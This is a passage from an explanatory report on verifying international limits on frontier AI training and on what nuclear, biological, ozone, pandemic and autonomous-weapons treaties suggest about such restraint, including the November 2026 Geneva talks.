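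The MIRI draft deals with this by banning research that makes training more efficient, but that ban would also have to be verified. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses software that would scan people's questions to AI models, and the models' answers, for signs of banned research. This would seriously intrude on privacy and would still miss work done in small secret data centres or on a whiteboard. Baker and colleagues think no fixed compute limit can hold forever. They would use verification to understand the newest abilities early, so that governments could prepare defences before those abilities spread.

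Developers can also improve a model after its main training. The MIRI draft bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further, but the sixteen unregistered chips in the earlier calculation could reach that limit in about six months. The registration threshold is therefore much less effective at enforcing this rule than the rule on main training. A limit on training also can't prevent improvements that need no training, such as giving the model better tools or more computing time for each answer.

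Distributed training makes hidden work easier still. A developer could put 16 chips in each of 100 ordinary buildings and connect them over the internet. If the chips worked as well as they would in one place, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days. Slow connections would probably delay this, but Harack and colleagues assume that engineers will largely solve the problem. The MIRI draft counts connected chips as one cluster wherever they are, which would make the arrangement illegal but wouldn't help inspectors find it. Inspectors would be more likely to notice the purchase of the 1,600 chips, for about $50 million.

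Scher and colleagues hope only to prevent large modifications to open-weight models that have already been released, since someone with a few chips could run such a model indefinitely without attracting attention. Each delay in reaching an agreement therefore puts more capable models permanently beyond its control, unless governments also restrict new open releases.

### Proof of compliance and early warning

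A government might want proof that its rival is keeping an agreement, or only enough warning to respond if the rival breaks it. Proof is much harder to get, because nobody can search every building in a large country.

Some proposals require only that each party get warning of what the others are doing. Deterrence by sabotage requires each superpower to notice a dangerous project before it succeeds. A company that promises to pause as long as its competitors do needs only to find out in time if one of them resumes. An article in War on the Rocks describes a more modest arrangement, in which the United States and China would accept limited monitoring to avoid surprising each other, but no restrictions on what either could build.

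Supporters of a halt or an exclusive laboratory need something closer to proof of compliance, because they think that one secret project could kill everyone. The IAEA-style and certification schemes need less certainty, since their international bodies mainly check whether national regulators are doing their jobs. These bodies may not notice that a regulator has ignored one small hidden cluster, but they would probably notice if it never inspected anybody.

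The time available to respond to a breach depends on where the limit on computation is set. A declared data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours, while the MIRI draft's procedure for a suspected breach could take about a week, so the draft would depend on constant monitoring at large sites. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, the same data centre would need 29 days to reach it, and weekly inspections would leave at least three weeks to respond.

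Early evidence will often be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest that a government should first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and finally demand that the data centre pause work. This gives an innocent company a chance to clear itself, but each step also gives a guilty company more time.

The United States and China could begin testing these methods without agreeing on any limit. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement. Each government could, for example, offer one ordinary commercial data centre for a trial and let its own engineers try to fool the other side's devices.

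## What earlier attempts at international restraint show

Some international agreements on dangerous technologies have lasted for decades despite imperfect verification. Five factors help explain which agreements worked: how many parties could make the technology, how visible its harm was, how easily outsiders could check compliance, how much states lost by giving it up, and whether the leading powers wanted an agreement. There are too few cases to prove which factor matters most, but they do disprove some common beliefs, such as the idea that a terrible enough disaster will force governments to cooperate.

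### The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was known worldwide. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new UN commission on atomic energy, proposed that an international authority control every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. Under his plan, no state could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

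Five days later the Soviet Union proposed instead that the Americans destroy their bombs first. It also refused to give up its veto. Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan that December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was useless without Soviet cooperation. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that Soviet leaders rejected the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy because they saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb, while the plan's international authority would have stopped Soviet scientists from learning. A fairer plan might also have failed, because Stalin had already ordered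 a crash programme to build a bomb. The Chinese government similarly suspects that American calls to slow AI down are meant to preserve American dominance.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 required much less of the superpowers, because it let them keep their weapons. By then each could destroy the other, and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and let IAEA inspectors check its uranium. The treaty is not the only reason so few countries have nuclear weapons, since American promises of protection also persuaded allies such as West Germany and Japan that they could manage without their own.

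Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency use records, cameras, seals and samples to check that nuclear material at declared sites has not gone missing. These checks missed a secret weapons programme that Iraq ran in the 1980s, partly at a complex that inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors discovered how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then wrote a stronger agreement that helps inspectors look for undeclared work, but countries can refuse to sign it.

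Inspectors found evidence that North Korea was hiding plutonium, but penalties did not stop it from building a bomb. Samples that the International Atomic Energy Agency took in 1992 contradicted the government's account of its plutonium, and the agency reported this to the Security Council the next year. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iran hid an enrichment plant until an exile group revealed it in 2002. Sanctions followed, then a 2015 deal that the United States abandoned three years later. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

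Many countries without nuclear weapons also think the nuclear powers have broken their promise to disarm. The treaty's review conference in May 2026 ended without consensus, according to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In October, 150 states backed a resolution that told the nuclear powers to meet their obligations. China and Russia voted against it, while the United States and France abstained. Even so, this unequal bargain has survived more than fifty years.

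### Biological weapons and the ozone layer

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons and has no inspectors. The United States lost little by giving these weapons up. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little need for biological ones, and partly because biological weapons were cheap enough for poorer enemies to copy.

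The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many at institutes that claimed to make vaccines and medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Western governments learned how big the programme was from scientists who defected, the first in 1989.

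The Soviet programme is a discouraging precedent for anyone who relies on whistleblowers to expose a secret AI project. In the invented example of 200 employees, a 1% chance of each person talking made exposure likely within a year. The Soviet programme had far more employees and kept most of its secrets for over fifteen years. Each person's chance of talking must therefore have been tiny. The state punished disclosure severely, and few of the programme's scientists could travel abroad.

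Negotiators spent several years on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would expose drug companies' secrets and still fail to catch a country determined to cheat. Opponents of inspecting AI companies now make the same two arguments. Both are stronger for small laboratories than for a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city.

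The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators and spray cans. It is probably the most successful environmental treaty. Every UN member has joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the substances it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

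The Montreal Protocol had several advantages. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and people could see it in satellite images. A fairly small group of companies made CFCs. DuPont, the largest, resisted limits at first, but it could sell substitutes and in 1988 promised to stop making CFCs. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the protocol, which made it costly to stay out. Poorer countries got extra time and, from 1991, a fund to help pay for the change.

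Researchers could also detect violations without entering a factory. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and the following year a team traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. This method wouldn't detect a secret AI training run, which releases nothing into the air that a foreign laboratory can sample.

The biggest difference for AI is the lack of a substitute. A refrigerator keeps food just as cold with another gas, but no harmless product does the same work as a more capable general-purpose model. Narrow AI could replace these models for some jobs, such as reading medical scans, but not for most of what customers buy them to do.

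### Whether health treaties bind states

The ozone talks were partly about health. American officials predicted millions of extra cases of skin cancer if CFC use kept growing, which made the cost of replacing the chemicals look small. Infectious disease treaties are a harder test of the doctors' approach to AI, because they commit governments to revealing embarrassing facts quickly and sometimes to sharing scarce medicines.

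The International Health Regulations impose binding duties. States rewrote them in 2005, after China had concealed the spread of SARS, and 196 countries accepted them. A government must tell the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency, and must maintain the laboratories and staff to detect one. The regulations contain no penalties, and the WHO has no right to send inspectors without permission.

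Many states ignored the International Health Regulations when Covid-19 broke out. The WHO first heard about the disease on 31 December 2019 from a notice on a Wuhan health authority's website, and it had to ask China for details. Dozens of governments then restricted travel against the WHO's advice. The regulations were still useful because they gave the WHO a legal basis for demanding information and gave every government an office to send it to. States could copy that arrangement for AI accidents fairly easily.

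The WHO estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic led to about 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. Even so, states needed more than three years to agree on a new treaty. In May 2025 they approved the Pandemic Agreement in committee by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. It explicitly gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations.

Negotiators left the hardest question to an annex. Under the planned system, countries would quickly share samples of dangerous germs, and participating drug companies would make 20% of their pandemic vaccines and medicines available to the WHO, at least half as a donation. Poorer countries want firm guarantees of something in return for their samples, while countries with large drug industries want looser terms. The annex was due in May 2026 and remains unfinished. States can't sign the agreement until they adopt the annex, so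 it still isn't binding on any country almost seven years after the first Covid cases.

The United States won't be among the first to sign. It left the WHO in January 2026, a year after President Trump gave notice, and the organisation lost its largest government donor. His administration had also rejected the 2024 amendments to the health regulations as a threat to American sovereignty.

Treating a danger as a health matter has therefore led states to accept a duty to report it, but not compulsory inspections or penalties. They have accepted more intrusive checks under the NPT, a security treaty. The doctors' approach may help with reporting AI accidents, and perhaps with testing standards, but the record gives little reason to think it would persuade Washington or Beijing to stop a training run.

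### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

The closest precedent is the UN's attempt to restrain lethal autonomous weapons, a military use of AI. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. The convention adds a separate protocol for each kind of weapon, and each protocol binds only the states that join it.

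The members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision by objecting, whereas only five countries have that power in the Security Council. A state that doesn't want to give up a weapon has reasons to block the negotiations even though it could stay out of the protocol. A ban can embarrass a country that never signed it, and allies that have signed may refuse to take part in operations that use the weapon.

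Decisions by consensus can still produce a ban. In 1995 the members adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, before any army was known to have used them in war, and 111 states now belong to it. Armies could give up these lasers without losing much, but they would lose far more by renouncing autonomous drones, which keep working when the enemy jams the radio link to the operator.

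The same dispute had already stopped progress at the convention's 2021 review conference. Russia didn't want to commit itself in advance and the United States preferred a non-binding text, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. In 2023 the members compromised by asking a group of government experts to write "elements" of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

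The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. It says states should use autonomous weapons only under a responsible human command, limit the targets, duration and area of an attack, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. It also says responsibility for using them can't pass to a machine.

Much of this restates existing law. The Red Cross complained that the experts could not agree on what to prohibit, and that a widely supported ban on weapons with unpredictable effects was left out of the final text. According to the news agency RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours changing the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

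### The votes in New York

The General Assembly decides by majority, so no single country can block its resolutions. Its disarmament committee has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023:

| Year | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The demands became stronger while the votes changed little. In 2025 the UN General Assembly asked the convention's members to complete the experts' elements "with a view to future negotiations". The resolution the committee approved on 29 October 2026 called on them to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it and China abstained, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The United States had supported the 2023 and 2024 resolutions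 but moved away from the majority as the call for a treaty became more specific.

These votes show that most governments want rules, but the votes can't create any. Many of the 163 states also have no autonomous weapons to give up, so they have less to lose than Russia by supporting rules.

### What happened in Geneva in November 2026

In 2023 António Guterres asked states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, was the last realistic chance to start negotiating one before the year ended.

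In a paper on 4 November, the Americans had argued that a non-binding document would be easier to update as technology changed, and that states could apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. They also said that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Nine days later, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed finishing a protocol within a year. Early in the conference, a clear majority supported another proposal, which allowed until 2028.

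| Proposal or decision | What states would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven countries | A binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal with majority support | A binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | A document of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

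Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day, and the conference never adopted one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the text then grew weaker, though Løvold works for Lex International, a legal group that wants a treaty. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday night the treaty's supporters offered "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements", which no longer promised a treaty.

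At around two on Saturday morning, the draft still required the experts to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its chief delegate reportedly said Moscow had not instructed him to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions.

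The experts now have until 2028 to write the document by consensus and to recommend whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. They will meet for 20 days over two years, which is fewer days than the seven countries wanted for 2027 alone. 日本時事新聞 bases its account on the adopted text of the final document, which the UN will issue as CCW/CONF.VII/11. The decision is a small advance because the experts must now write an agreement, whereas before they had to list what one might contain.

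Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that others might view it less favourably (*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, Associated Press in the Los Angeles Times, 2026). She also said that the way to a binding treaty was "still open" (*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, Anews, 2026). It is, but Russia or the United States can block a treaty in 2028 by objecting again.

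### Who blocked a treaty, and why

Russia did the most to stop negotiations. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that diplomats told The Guardian that Russia stalled deliberately, while the American delegates looked for wording everyone could accept. Russia is fighting a war in which both sides depend on drones, so a limit would restrict weapons it may want to use soon.

The Americans opposed a binding protocol but did not block the conference. They pointed out that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of weapons that same week, but the two leaders' understanding has no agreed text. The American argument about civilians has some merit, because a drone that can recognise an army truck may kill fewer bystanders than artillery aimed at the same road. But it only supports permitting some autonomous weapons. The Red Cross wants to ban those that are unpredictable or that target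 people, and only restrict the rest, so a drone that attacks empty trucks could still be legal.

China said it was open to a protocol, but it has long defined the weapons it would ban very narrowly, as ones that nobody can stop once they are launched and that change their own behaviour beyond what their users expect. It could accept a ban on those without giving up any militarily useful weapons.

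The positions of France and Germany are unclear. Both were among 50 states that asked in October for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises The Guardian's report before the conference. But Antena 3's summary of the newspaper's later report lists both among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. The summaries don't show whether either government supported negotiations in public while trying to weaken the result.

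Supporters of a treaty could now leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, and finished both treaties quickly because the objectors didn't take part. The landmine treaty's members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian invasion.

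日本時事新聞 raises the same problem for Japan. If Japan joined a treaty on autonomous weapons but North Korea, Russia and China did not, it would give up weapons that its neighbours could still use against it. A majority vote would therefore produce a treaty and put more pressure on countries that refused to sign, but those with the most advanced weapons could go on building them.

### How frontier AI compares

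The table applies the five tests to all these cases and to frontier AI. The ratings are rough.

| Case | Parties able to do it | Visible harm | Ease of checking | Cost of giving it up | Leading powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | One, with another close behind | Very high | Untested | Very high | Divided |
| NPT | Five at first, with dozens more able to try | Very high | Good at declared sites, poor elsewhere | Low for the superpowers, high for some others | Both superpowers in favour |
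| Biological weapons | Dozens | Low | Very poor | Low for the United States | Both superpowers joined, and one cheated |
| Ozone | A small group of companies | High | Good | Low once substitutes existed | United States in favour |
| Pandemic rules | Every country | Very high | Fair | Moderate | United States left the WHO |
| Autonomous weapons | Dozens | Growing | Very poor | High | United States and Russia opposed |
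| Frontier AI | A few companies, mostly in two countries | High for hacking, none yet for extinction | Good for large sites, poor for small ones | High | United States opposed to global control, China opposed to slowing down |

An agreement to restrain frontier AI would need few parties, and compliance would be fairly easy to verify, at least for large training runs. But states would have to give up a lot, and the leading powers offer little support. The Baruch Plan and the talks on autonomous weapons failed for these same reasons. In 1946 and again after Covid, visible harm on a huge scale led governments to negotiate but not to accept strong controls, so an AI disaster might also lead to a summit and a weak treaty.

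Support from the leading powers seems close to essential for a treaty that restrains them, but it isn't enough. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the ban on biological weapons, but the treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it until it collapsed. Limits can also become easier to accept when there is an alternative. DuPont accepted limits on CFCs once it had substitutes to sell, so research into safer kinds of AI could make an agreement easier to reach.

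### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Hatz found that researchers disagree about how much nuclear history can inform AI governance. Most of the works she reviewed that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress the model's limits as well as its appeal. She still thinks the comparison is useful, partly because failed nuclear policies can serve as warnings and bold ones can lead people to consider ideas they would otherwise dismiss.

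The US government owned its nuclear weapons, so President Truman could have ordered every American bomb destroyed. The private companies that own AI systems can lobby against a law that would restrain them and, if it passes, challenge it in court. The ozone treaty is a better guide than the NPT to restraining such companies.

AI also has far more everyday uses than nuclear technology. Inspectors can often tell peaceful nuclear work from weapons work. Most power stations run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while a bomb normally needs about 90%. No similar measurement separates harmless AI models from dangerous ones, because the same model can help an accountant or a hacker. Limits on training compute are a crude substitute, and they would affect many harmless businesses.

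The greatest difference is that people can copy software. Inspectors can weigh uranium and notice when some is missing, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. South Africa could dismantle its six bombs and account for the uranium, whereas a company that says it has deleted a dangerous model can't prove that no copy exists. According to a study of computing power cited by Hatz, publishing a model's weights has no nuclear equivalent, and chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive.

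Secrecy may not hold either. Soviet spies stole important designs from the Manhattan Project, even though it had armed guards and censored its workers' letters. Another work in the review therefore concludes that AI companies shouldn't put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful system. Even with security that strict, their rivals would be close behind, leaving little time for the research.

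Hatz also cites Mauricio Baker, who argued in 2023 that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying past nuclear ones if inspectors focused on chips and governments prepared the methods early. His argument applies best before a company trains a model, while it still needs thousands of chips in one place. Once the weights have leaked, biology is a closer comparison, because a laboratory can grow more of a germ from a tiny sample.
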